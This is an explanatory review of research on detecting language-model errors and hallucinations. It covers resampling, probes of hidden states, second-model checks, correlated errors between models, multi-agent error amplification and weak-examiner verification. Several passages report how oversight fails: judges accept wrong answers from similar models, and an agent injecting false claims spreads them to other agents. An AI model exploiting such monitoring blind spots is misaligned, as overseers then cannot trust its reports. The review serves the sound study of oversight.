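Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors "detect consistency, not correctness". That fits the TruthfulQA results well but is too strong for the other two tests, where most of the detectors also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On Wiki-FACTOR, the version of SelfCheckGPT tested was more clearly related to correctness (p = 0.001) than to consistency (p = 0.058).

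A p-value doesn't measure how well a detector works, because it can be very small even when the difference between two averages is tiny, as long as the difference has the same direction in nearly every model. Averaging discards information about individual answers, and Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that the detectors may be more useful than this analysis suggests. The models are old (the newest is Llama 3 8B), and the tests are all multiple-choice, whereas chatbot users mostly ask open questions. The results support the view that detectors follow consistency more closely than truth, but they don't show how many errors a detector would miss.

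### Errors that disappear when the prompt changes

Tan and colleagues only repeated their questions, so some of the errors they count as persistent may disappear when an examiner rewords the question. GPT-3.5's claim that 3691 is not prime disappeared after such a rewording.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied errors caused by changing a model's instructions. They asked three open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and selected those that each model answered correctly six times out of six. They then asked the same questions with other instructions, including requests to be accurate, text in the voice of a hesitant user, and a story about a student who only needs to pass a test. The models got 4 to 14 percent of these questions wrong.

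Even a request for accuracy could cause an error. Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the researchers added an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" and replaced the three example questions with a single one.

The researchers used *steering*, which changes a model's hidden states while it is answering, to check that the models still contained the right answers. They calculated the average hidden state for right answers and for wrong ones, then moved the current state in the direction from the wrong average to the right one. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on questions that a model had previously answered correctly six times out of six, but only 5 to 7 percent of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. The difference supports their classification, although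 steering failed to correct most errors of either kind.

Simhi and colleagues also measured how certain the models were, using token probabilities and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated the wrong answers from the right ones. Between 9 and 43 percent of the errors were still on the "certain" side, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A detector using the same measure would miss the same share of errors, since they chose the best threshold.

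However, these confident errors often depended on the instructions. On Natural Questions, the researchers compared the confident errors that a model made under different instructions. On average, the errors shared by two sets of instructions made up 13 to 41 percent of all the confident errors made under either, compared with 4 to 14 percent for randomly chosen errors. This overlap is too large to be chance, but most confident errors under one set of instructions were not confident errors under another. An examiner who repeats a question should therefore also vary the instructions and examples around it.

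### How many errors survive rewording

Kim and colleagues tested this more thoroughly with Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again, using up to 30 rewordings, several instructions and five sampling settings. With ten rewordings, the models gave a correct answer at least once for 62 percent of the questions and only wrong answers for 36 percent. For the remaining 2 percent, they never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

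The 36 percent is only roughly the share of persistent errors, because a model can give a different wrong answer each time. The seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34 percent of the errors that were never corrected and 36 percent of those that some change corrected. They may have done about as well on both because many of the uncorrected errors varied from one answer to the next, so resampling could still detect them.

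Among questions that got a correct answer at all, the typical one got it from only 17 percent of rewordings with Gemma and 13 percent with Llama. If each rewording has a 15 percent chance, four rewordings will produce at least one correct answer 48 percent of the time, and ten will do so 80 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four rewordings are enough for SAC3, but that may be too few for errors like these. A different wrong answer would also reveal a conflict, so an examiner doesn't need the correct one, but the calculation is still a reason to try more rewordings when a claim matters.

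Kim and colleagues also added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions with only confident wrong answers fell from 36 to 4 percent, and the share with an expression of uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. Rewording therefore left many errors uncorrected on questions where the model would express uncertainty if prompted to.

This result looks better than it is, because one "I don't know" among dozens of answers was enough to move a question out of the first group. The same instruction could also make a model withhold correct answers, as a similar instruction did with Qwen in Tran's experiment. On average, the seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the few confident errors that remained, but this is a rough estimate because the detectors' results differed widely.

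### Looking for persistent errors inside the model

Even when a model's answers all agree, its internal states may contain a sign of the error. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on internal states were better than other uncertainty-based methods at detecting errors that no rewording corrected. In Tan and colleagues' test, a classifier trained on internal states averaged 0.81 on persistent errors, and 0.75 when trained on a different set of questions.

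Cheang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is using something it has learned about the subject, which it does when making associated errors as much as when answering correctly. Their best classifier scored only 0.63 to 0.69 on associated errors. They also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training on ordinary errors, it declined 82 percent of new questions that led to ordinary errors, but also 29.5 percent of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33 percent of new questions that led to such errors.

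Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, measure how easily small disturbances affect an answer. They suppose that a model learns a true fact from many different texts, and that small changes to its parameters therefore have little effect on the answer. They expect a falsehood memorized from a few texts to be more fragile, even if the model gives it with high confidence.

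Their method uses the *loss*, a number that is low when the model gives the answer a high probability, and the *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a separate program finds the main name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan".
2. The software calculates the gradient g of the loss for that name, using only the parameters in the last block of the network.
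3. It adds a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and calculates the gradient again, giving g′.
4. It computes the score S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

Here ‖g‖ is the size of the original gradient, and cos(g, g′) is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction. An answer gets a high score if its gradient is large and the noise changes the gradient's direction.

When five samples from Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B largely agreed, the method had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78 on three sets of questions. It beat the best of six other detectors by about 0.12 on SQuAD for both models, but by only 0.005 to 0.03 on the other two sets.

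These scores should be treated with caution for several reasons. Discrete semantic entropy reached 0.76 on one of the sets, although it should score about 0.5 if the samples for every question agree. The selected questions must therefore include many errors for which the samples vary, which makes this test easier than Tan and colleagues'. Liew and colleagues also labelled answers right or wrong by their similarity to the reference answer, which can confuse related names. In a broader test of Llama 2 on SQuAD, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 depending on the amount of noise, although they report that the amount hardly affects the results.

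The theory behind the score also has a gap. It assumes that the gradient is zero before the noise is added, but then ‖g‖ and every score would be zero. In practice the gradient isn't zero, and it tends to be larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability. Part of the score may therefore measure ordinary confidence instead of fragility.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare but true facts, because a model also learns these from only a few texts. They consider this acceptable where mistakes have serious consequences. But obscure facts are often the ones a reader most needs to check, and a detector that treats rarity as a sign of falsehood would be least useful for checking them. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, so users of commercial chatbots cannot apply it.

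## Checking answers against a different model

Asking the same model a question repeatedly does not expose an error it makes every time. A second model may have learned the correct fact, or at least a different falsehood. If the examinee gives Salesforce Tower as California's tallest building ten times out of ten and another model's answer is the Wilshire Grand Center, at least one of them is wrong.

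Resampling alone can miss many errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers that graduate students had collected from OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 percent of the answers agreed in 77 percent of GPT-4.1's sets. The agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those sets.

An examiner can use a second model in three ways:

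- The second model answers the same question, and software compares the two models' answers.
- It reads the examinee's answer and judges whether it is true.
- It reads the answer, and a trained classifier looks for signs of an error in its hidden states.

### Comparing answers

SAC3 uses its second model in the first way. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first estimated how much resampling could improve without a second model. They trained a neural network to predict errors from the entailment scores between a model's ten resampled answers. The best existing formulas did almost as well as the network, so new formulas would probably improve little on them.

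They then drew ten answers from a second model too, and computed two numbers:

D_self = 1 − (average entailment among the examinee's answers)

D_cross = 1 − (average entailment between the examinee's answers and the second model's)

The suspicion score is a weighted average, (1 − λ)D_self + λD_cross. Suppose the examinee answers "Salesforce Tower" ten times, while the second model gives that answer three times and "Wilshire Grand Center" seven times. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and different answers have a similarity of 0, D_self is 0 and D_cross is 0.7. Increasing λ from 0 to 0.5 then raises the claim's score from 0 to 0.35.

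With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the AUROC rose by up to 0.10 on SQuAD and TriviaQA and 0.07 on Natural Questions, averaged over the examinees. But a 70-billion-parameter model checking one with 7 billion adds ten times the computation that resampling took. Xue and colleagues therefore consult the second model only in some cases:

1. If D_self is below a lower threshold, the software accepts the claim.
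2. If D_self is above an upper threshold, it rejects the claim.
3. Otherwise, it asks the second model and decides by D_cross.

Use of the second model fell only modestly. To keep 95 percent of the improvement, it still had to answer 72 to 86.5 percent of the questions, depending on the question set. To keep 70 percent of the improvement, it had to answer 40 to 49 percent. Someone also has to label several hundred answers as right or wrong to set the thresholds.

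This rule also handles persistent errors poorly. In the Salesforce Tower example, D_self is 0, so the software would normally accept the claim at the first step without querying the second model. To catch persistent errors, it would be better to query the second model when the examinee's answers agree, since disagreement is already a warning. With an accurate examinee, this would avoid few queries to the second model, because most of the examinee's answers agree.

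### Asking for a verdict

A model needs only one short reply to judge an answer, but it may accept a false answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without giving the judges the right answers. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, accepted 71 percent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But when the researchers asked the questions in multiple-choice form, the small Qwen model got 41 percent right and Llama got 51 percent. If the small model was no more accurate without the options, the judge accepted at least half of its wrong answers.

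All nine judges tended to accept more answers from models whose mistakes resembled their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and acceptance still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. They acknowledge that this does not prove similarity causes the leniency.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler version in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using one strong model's answers as the key to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. This overrated models less accurate than the strong model, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models because they lost marks for right answers where the strong model was wrong.

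### Reading the second model's internal states

In the third approach, the second model neither answers nor judges. The *cross-model probe* of Tan and colleagues (a probe is a classifier that reads hidden states) works as follows:

1. The examinee answers the question.
2. The second model reads the question and the answer, without writing anything.
3. One small neural network turns the examinee's hidden state at the last token into an error score, s_M. Another does the same with the second model's hidden state and produces s_V.
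4. The software combines the scores: S = (1 − λ)s_M + λs_V.

The researchers try values of λ from 0 to 1 and keep the one that works best on separate questions. They need labelled answers to train the two networks, but checking each new answer then takes only one pass through the second model, instead of ten or more extra samples.

The table shows the AUROC averaged over four examinees and two question sets. The second model was Llama 3.1 70B when the examinee was Qwen2.5 14B, and Qwen2.5 14B for the other three examinees.

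| Classifiers trained on | Type of error | Examinee's states only | Both models' states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same question set | Persistent | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| The same question set | Unstable | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| The other question set | Persistent | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| The other question set | Unstable | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The second model helped more with persistent errors than with unstable ones, although persistent errors remained harder to detect. Tan and colleagues tested four second models on Qwen2.5 7B's persistent errors on the science questions to find out which work best. The examinee's own hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.825.

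| Second model | Best λ | Second model's states only | Both models' states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

They recommend a large model from a different family, but size made most of the difference. Changing the family added only about 0.01, which is weak evidence for using a different family because it comes from one examinee and one question set.

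On their own, the small models did slightly worse than the examinee, but adding their scores still improved detection, so their hidden states contained useful information that the examinee's lacked. With the large models, the examinee's states added almost nothing, and for Qwen2.5 72B the best λ gave them no weight. A version that uses only the second model's states could also check a commercial chatbot, whose hidden states are not available.

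Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether a smaller model can help detect hallucinations without access to the examinee's hidden states. They ran SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on answers by Mistral 7B and used classifiers to look for the token at which each hallucinated passage began. The best classifier reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.242 with SmolLM2's hidden states and 0.221 with Mistral's own, compared with 0.005 for random guessing.

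This is weak evidence that outside observers do better. SmolLM2 had the advantage with three of the five classifiers and Mistral with the other two. The test contained only 57 of the tokens the classifiers had to find, and the researchers trained each classifier only once. The answers came from RAGTruth, which labels departures from supplied passages, so the test measured faithfulness to those passages rather than factual truth.

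### How often models share errors

All three approaches work less well if both models have learned the same falsehood. Tan and colleagues are optimistic about this problem. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a persistent error. This result covers one pair of models, and Llama was five times as large, so it may simply have answered many of the questions correctly.

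Kim, Garg and colleagues found much more overlap in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, which covered 349 models and usually had ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

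These results don't necessarily conflict, because the percentages have different denominators. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 200 wrong and model B gets 150 wrong. Both are wrong on 100, and on 60 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 60/100 | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, when A is wrong | 60/200 | 30% |
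| Same wrong answer, when at least one is wrong | 60/250 | 24% |
| Both wrong, compared with independent errors | 100/30 | 3.3 times |

Kim, Garg and colleagues use the first measure, and Tan and colleagues use a strict form of the second, in which both models must repeat the error every time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the third. If Llama was wrong on 16 percent of the questions behind the 9.6 percent figure, and gave Qwen's answer in 60 percent of those cases, the overlap would be 9.6 percent. An examiner needs the second measure, which is the share of the examinee's errors that the other model would confirm.

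Multiple choice also raises agreement by chance, because four options leave only three ways to be wrong. Ding found that some of the models' consistency on GPQA came from the position of the options. Two models that both favour the first option will share errors without sharing a misconception, so random choice among the wrong options is an imperfect baseline. He therefore compared GPT and Claude models with a baseline that preserves each model's overall pattern of answers. The two smaller pairs still chose the same wrong answers more often than this baseline predicted.

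Accuracy complicates comparisons between models as well. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least 80 percent of the questions. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, this is roughly

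c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

(The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.) With four options, two models that are each 90 percent accurate have an expected agreement of 0.813. If they agree on 88 percent of the questions, κ is 0.36. Two models that are each 50 percent accurate have an expected agreement of 0.333, so agreeing on only 60 percent of the questions gives a slightly higher κ of 0.40.

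Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare each of 130 open models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. Both groups tested models from early 2025 or before on multiple-choice questions, so it is unknown how large the effect is when current chatbots answer open-ended questions.

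Recent tests still find that different models often make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models on judging which of two answers was better. Three judges from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. This task depends partly on preferences, so the figure may not apply to factual questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

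Some shared errors come from conventions, such as the choice of units, rather than from wrong facts. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six cases in which four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. In two of them, the marking was mistaken. In another, all four models gave an energy as 1900 kJ/mol when the reference answer was 11.44 kJ/g. These are the same quantity in different units, so the models' answer is wrong only if the question asked for energy per gram.

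### Models that see each other's answers

Two models can also share an error because one has read the other's answer. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied this with six agents built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 1,317 questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA over five rounds, and after the first round they saw answers that other agents had given in the previous round. The *amplification factor* is the rate of false claims in the last round divided by the rate in the first.

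When nobody interfered, false claims did not become more common. The amplification factor was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another. It rose to 1.28 when one agent inserted false claims in the first round, and to 1.45 when the program that checked claims was biased towards accepting false ones. The factor under attack also depended on how the agents were connected. It was 1.18 when they formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent saw every other agent's answers, and 1.45 when a few agents acted as hubs.

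The exact numbers are unreliable. For example, with the biased checker, the rate of false claims rose from 0.089 to 0.164, which is a factor of 1.84, not 1.45. But the direction is consistent across the attacks, so an examiner has a reason to collect both models' answers before either sees the other's. The examiner can ask a judge for its own answer before showing it the claim it has to judge.

### Is the second model just a fact-checker?

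One objection to checking answers against a second model is that a better-informed model is just a reference source. Xue and colleagues point out that if the second model always gave the true answer, its average agreement with the examinee would be the probability that the examinee is right. The cross-model probe's results with large models also fit this description, since the examinee's own states hardly mattered. In such cases, the user could ask the better model the original question and skip the examination.

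But a second model can be useful without being better. Xue and colleagues improved detection by using the older, smaller Llama 2 13B to check Llama 3 70B, though detection was best when they consulted the weaker model on only some questions. To see how this can happen, suppose an examinee gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a weaker model gets 800 right.

| | Examinee right | Examinee wrong | Total |
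| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second model gives the same answer | 760 | 30 | 790 |
| Second model gives a different answer | 140 | 70 | 210 |

Disagreement raises the chance that the examinee is wrong from 10 to 33 percent, and agreement lowers it to about 4 percent. The examinee is right in 140 of the 210 disagreements and the second model in only 40, so replacing the examinee's answers with the second model's would correct 40 errors and introduce 140. The second model's answers are therefore a poor way to correct the examinee's, but its disagreements still flag 70 percent of the examinee's errors.

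The results of the Colombian law test were similar. The best of the 15 models answered 90.5 percent of the questions correctly, and for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. So some other model had the right answer for about 83 percent of the best model's errors. But a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right, because the models with the right answer were often outvoted.

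A disagreement can also suggest a better question. In the Salesforce Tower example, the second model names a different building, so the examiner can ask the examinee how tall each building is and check whether the answers contradict its claim.

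## When the examined model knows more than its examiner

A second model can suggest good questions if it knows something that the examinee got wrong. But an examiner may know less than the examinee about the whole subject. For example, a conference organiser may ask a model for a schedule they could not have worked out themselves. Such an examiner has a harder task than the one in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, where one model mostly played both roles.

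An examiner has to choose questions, recognise contradictions between the answers and decide which answer is false. These tasks require different amounts of knowledge. Suppose a model says in one answer that an octahedron has six vertices and in another that it has eight. An examiner who knows no geometry can see that the answers conflict, but has to count the vertices or look the number up to decide between them. If the model says "eight" every time, the examiner needs to know something like Euler's formula to realise that asking about faces and edges could expose the error.

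A less informed examiner may therefore establish that an error exists without being able to locate it. This is still useful because the user then knows not to rely on either answer.

### Rules that need no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method for testing models whose answers nobody can check directly. An examiner looks for a rule of the form

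P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

Here x₁, x₂, … are questions, and y₁, y₂, … are their unknown correct answers. If the questions satisfy P, the correct answers must satisfy Q, so if the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. The examiner must be able to check P and Q but doesn't need to know any of the correct answers.

| P: how the questions are related | Q: what must be true of the correct answers |
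| --- | --- |
| One chess position without pawns is the other with the board rotated | Both positions have the same value |
| One question asks whether an event will happen, the other whether it won't | The two probabilities add up to 1 |
| The questions ask for the men's 100-metre world record in 2028 and in 2032 | The later time is not slower |
| One question asks whether Argentina will win the World Cup, the other whether it will survive the group stage | The second probability is at least as high as the first |

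Chess is a good test because programs play far better than people. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, so turning or reflecting the board did not change who should win. Leela's ratings of the original and the turned or reflected board still differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases. They differed by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a certain win, in 0.09 percent (about 180 positions).

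A beginner could find all 180 of these errors by rotating the board, but would have to analyse the position better than Leela did to say which rating was wrong. Occasionally the wrong rating is easier to identify. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to 0, because the move let White force checkmate. A person can confirm that the earlier estimate was wrong by following the forced checkmate move by move.

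More computation reduced these failures slowly. When Leela searched eight times as many possible continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relation was close to a power law, so if the trend continued, cutting failures to a tenth would take roughly 13 to 78 times as much search.

The choice of questions also affected how often contradictions appeared. When Fluri and colleagues swapped the two sides in 400,000 positions from a database of real games, only 0.07 percent of the ratings differed by more than 0.1. They also searched for contradictions with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that have produced the largest differences so far. With Leela at a higher strength, ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.05 percent of random positions and in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of those found by the algorithm. An examiner can run such a search without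 any skill at chess, because measuring the size of a contradiction doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

Perfect consistency would still not prove that the ratings are correct, because a program that rated every chess position as a draw would satisfy all the rotation rules.

### Consistent forecasts and accurate forecasts

Nobody can look up the answer to a question about the future, so even the best-informed examiner has to check forecasts indirectly. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of questions asking whether an event would happen and whether it wouldn't. In 10.9 percent of pairs, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Rewordings of the same question produced forecasts more than 0.2 apart in 12.5 percent of cases. When they repeated identical questions, they found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of these large differences.

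GPT-4's violations of Bayes' rule, P(A | B) P(B) = P(B | A) P(A), exceeded the threshold of 0.2 in 58.8 percent of cases. This rate is much higher than the others but not comparable with them, because the researchers took the square root of the difference between the two sides. Any difference above 0.04 therefore exceeded the threshold.

They also tried to make the forecasts more consistent by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite question and answer both together. This cut the rate of large violations on opposite questions from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but the rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent, so the forecasts did not become more consistent in general.

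A year later, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, proposed a common scale for such violations, based on betting. Suppose a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. A bettor who can trade at those prices sells one ticket on each party for 60 cents, promising to pay a dollar if that party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1. The size of the violation is the profit that a bettor could guarantee under a standard set of market rules. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast r, it is

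V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

If p is 0.5 and r is 0.6, V is 0.010. If p is 0.89 and r is 0.01, V is 0.057, although the sum of p and r is again 0.1 away from 1. The measure penalises contradictions more heavily when a forecast is close to certainty.

Forecasters with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some of the ten rules, such as those involving conditional probabilities, while violations of other rules were only weakly related to accuracy. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50 percent, to avoid exaggerating the relationship. The results suggest that an examiner could use consistency to choose between two forecasters before any of the events happen. But because the correlations compare whole forecasting systems, they don't show which of a forecaster's individual predictions is wrong.

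Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a forecaster with a program that adjusts related forecasts until nobody can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used but not on others, and they did not become more accurate. A contradiction between forecasts doesn't show which way to adjust them. For example, if a model gives an event a 50 percent chance and its opposite 70 percent, the nearest consistent pair is 40 and 60. That change makes the forecast for the event worse if the event happens and better if it doesn't.

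In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found the same with GPT-5.1, a newer model that could search the news. They compared several ways of repairing its forecasts.

| Repair | Change in violations | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move to the nearest consistent forecasts | −100% | −2.8% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile them | −100% | +4.0% |
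| Train a language model to reconcile them, using the forecaster's reasoning | −83% to −86% | −9.3% |

The two repairs that removed every contradiction improved accuracy a little or reduced it. The trained model improved accuracy the most, though it left some contradictions. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the forecaster's reasoning from the model, the improvement shrank to 2.7 percent. Most of the gain apparently came from the evidence behind the forecasts, which can show which of two conflicting numbers is wrong.

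Improving accuracy seems to improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training models on how events turned out reduces the violations that Paleka and colleagues measure, even though the training does not target them. It also notes that substantial violations remain in models that use extended reasoning. But the results depend on how difficult the check is. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most of the models tested did very well on two simple rules about the possible outcomes of a single event. A model can probably keep those probabilities consistent more easily than its answers to separately worded questions.

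### A weaker model as examiner

For factual questions, an examiner can ask the examinee to justify its answer and then test the justification. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried this with examiners that were mostly smaller than the examinee. They call the method *prover-verifier deliberation*, with the examinee as prover and the examiner as verifier. It works as follows:

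1. The examinee chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims and a short explanation.
2. The examiner accepts the answer, rejects it because of a clear error, or challenges the weakest of the supporting claims.
3. After a challenge, the examinee defends that claim or changes its answer, and the examiner decides again.
4. If the examiner has not reached a verdict after 12 turns, the software counts this as a rejection.

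The researchers treat an answer as reliable only if the examiner accepts it and the examinee never changes it. The table shows their results on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

| Examinee | Examiner | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, which must challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
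| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro, with up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% |

High accuracy among the accepted answers does not by itself show that the examiner is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about 94 percent of all the questions correctly when Flash-Lite examined it, which means most of the answers Flash-Lite rejected were also right, so the last column matters as much as the one before it. GPT-5.5-pro did better with the same examinee, but it averaged more than 14 rounds of challenges, and the whole procedure took about 29 model calls per question, compared with three to six for the others.

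Sedoc and colleagues argue that an examiner can catch faulty reasoning without knowing the subject, by asking how one step follows from another. For example, a wrong sign in a chemical calculation can make two supporting claims incompatible. As evidence, the researchers cite the 93 chemistry questions, where every answer GPT-5.4-mini accepted was right. But it accepted only about 15 answers (16 percent), and more than half of those it rejected were also right. An examiner can avoid accepting wrong answers by being very strict, although it would be unlikely to avoid all of them by luck.

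When the examinee is mistaken about a fact, its supporting claims may still be fully consistent with one another. Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge that the examiner then needs some knowledge of its own.

Resampling did slightly better than the stricter Haiku examiner. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and accepted the answer if all eight responses agreed. Resampling accepted 72 percent of the answers, and 91.5 percent of those were right. The Haiku examiner accepted 65 percent, of which 89.9 percent were right. Resampling used eight calls per question, and the examination used about six.

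Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times to 142 questions, and 12 of these answers were wrong. Resampling could not have caught these errors, but Haiku rejected 8 of the 12. It also rejected 27 of the 130 correct answers. Overall, 8 percent of the answers that Sonnet gave eight times were wrong, compared with 4 percent of those Haiku accepted and 23 percent of those it rejected. These figures are rough because there were only 12 errors, but they are direct evidence that a smaller model's questions can expose some errors that repetition misses.

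The same three researchers report different figures for Sonnet and Haiku in a later paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). In that paper, Haiku accepted 108 of the 198 answers (55 percent), and 93.5 percent of those were right. The two sets of results cannot come from the same run, so both are best treated as approximate.

On harder questions, the method can fail completely. Sedoc and colleagues tested it on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic fields. When Haiku examined Sonnet, 15.2 percent of the accepted answers were right, compared with 22.3 percent of the rest. Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25 percent of its right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not assess at all. This is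 plausible, but the difference in accuracy was small enough that it could be due to chance. With a stronger pair, GPT-5.5 examined by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59 percent of the accepted answers were right, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

Sedoc and colleagues are mistaken in describing the collapse as a warning that users can observe without knowing the correct answers. As Zhang and colleagues themselves point out, calculating the accuracy of the accepted answers requires knowing which are correct. Without a set of questions with known answers, a user of Sonnet and Haiku would have seen a normal mix of acceptances and rejections.

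Having a stronger model argue for its answer can make a weaker judge less reliable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that such arguments made judges agree with both right and wrong answers. Letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect in a preliminary test, while adding an independent critic helped in three of five pairings.

### How many passed checks are enough

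None of these examiners comes with a guarantee about how likely it is to accept a particular false claim. Zhang and colleagues investigate when a person with limited time and knowledge could give such a guarantee. They borrow from *interactive proofs* in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

Their main example is a model that proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of what this requires: every session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and sessions that share a speaker or room must not overlap. The organiser then draws a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. For example, if Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the schedule fails the check on those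 two sessions whatever the model replies.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates one. If each check is drawn at random from the full list, it has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the violation, so the chance that n checks all miss it is (19/20)ⁿ. This is 60 percent after 10 checks and 21 percent after 30. An organiser who wants it below 5 percent needs 59 checks, which bring it to 4.8 percent.

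Zhang and colleagues generalise this with a running score:

1. The score starts at 1.
2. After each passed check, the examiner divides the score by q, the highest probability with which a false claim could pass that check.
3. If a check fails, the examiner rejects the claim.
4. If the score reaches 1/δ, the examiner accepts the claim. Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

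In the schedule example, q is 19/20 and δ is 0.05, so the score has to reach 20. After 59 passes it is 20.6. The rule works because the score of a false claim does not grow on average. Each check multiplies it by 1/q with a probability of at most q and otherwise sets it to zero, so its expected value stays at or below 1. If it had more than a 5 percent chance of reaching 20, its expected value would be above 1. The guarantee holds however the model answers, even if the examiner looks at the score after every check and stops once it is high enough.

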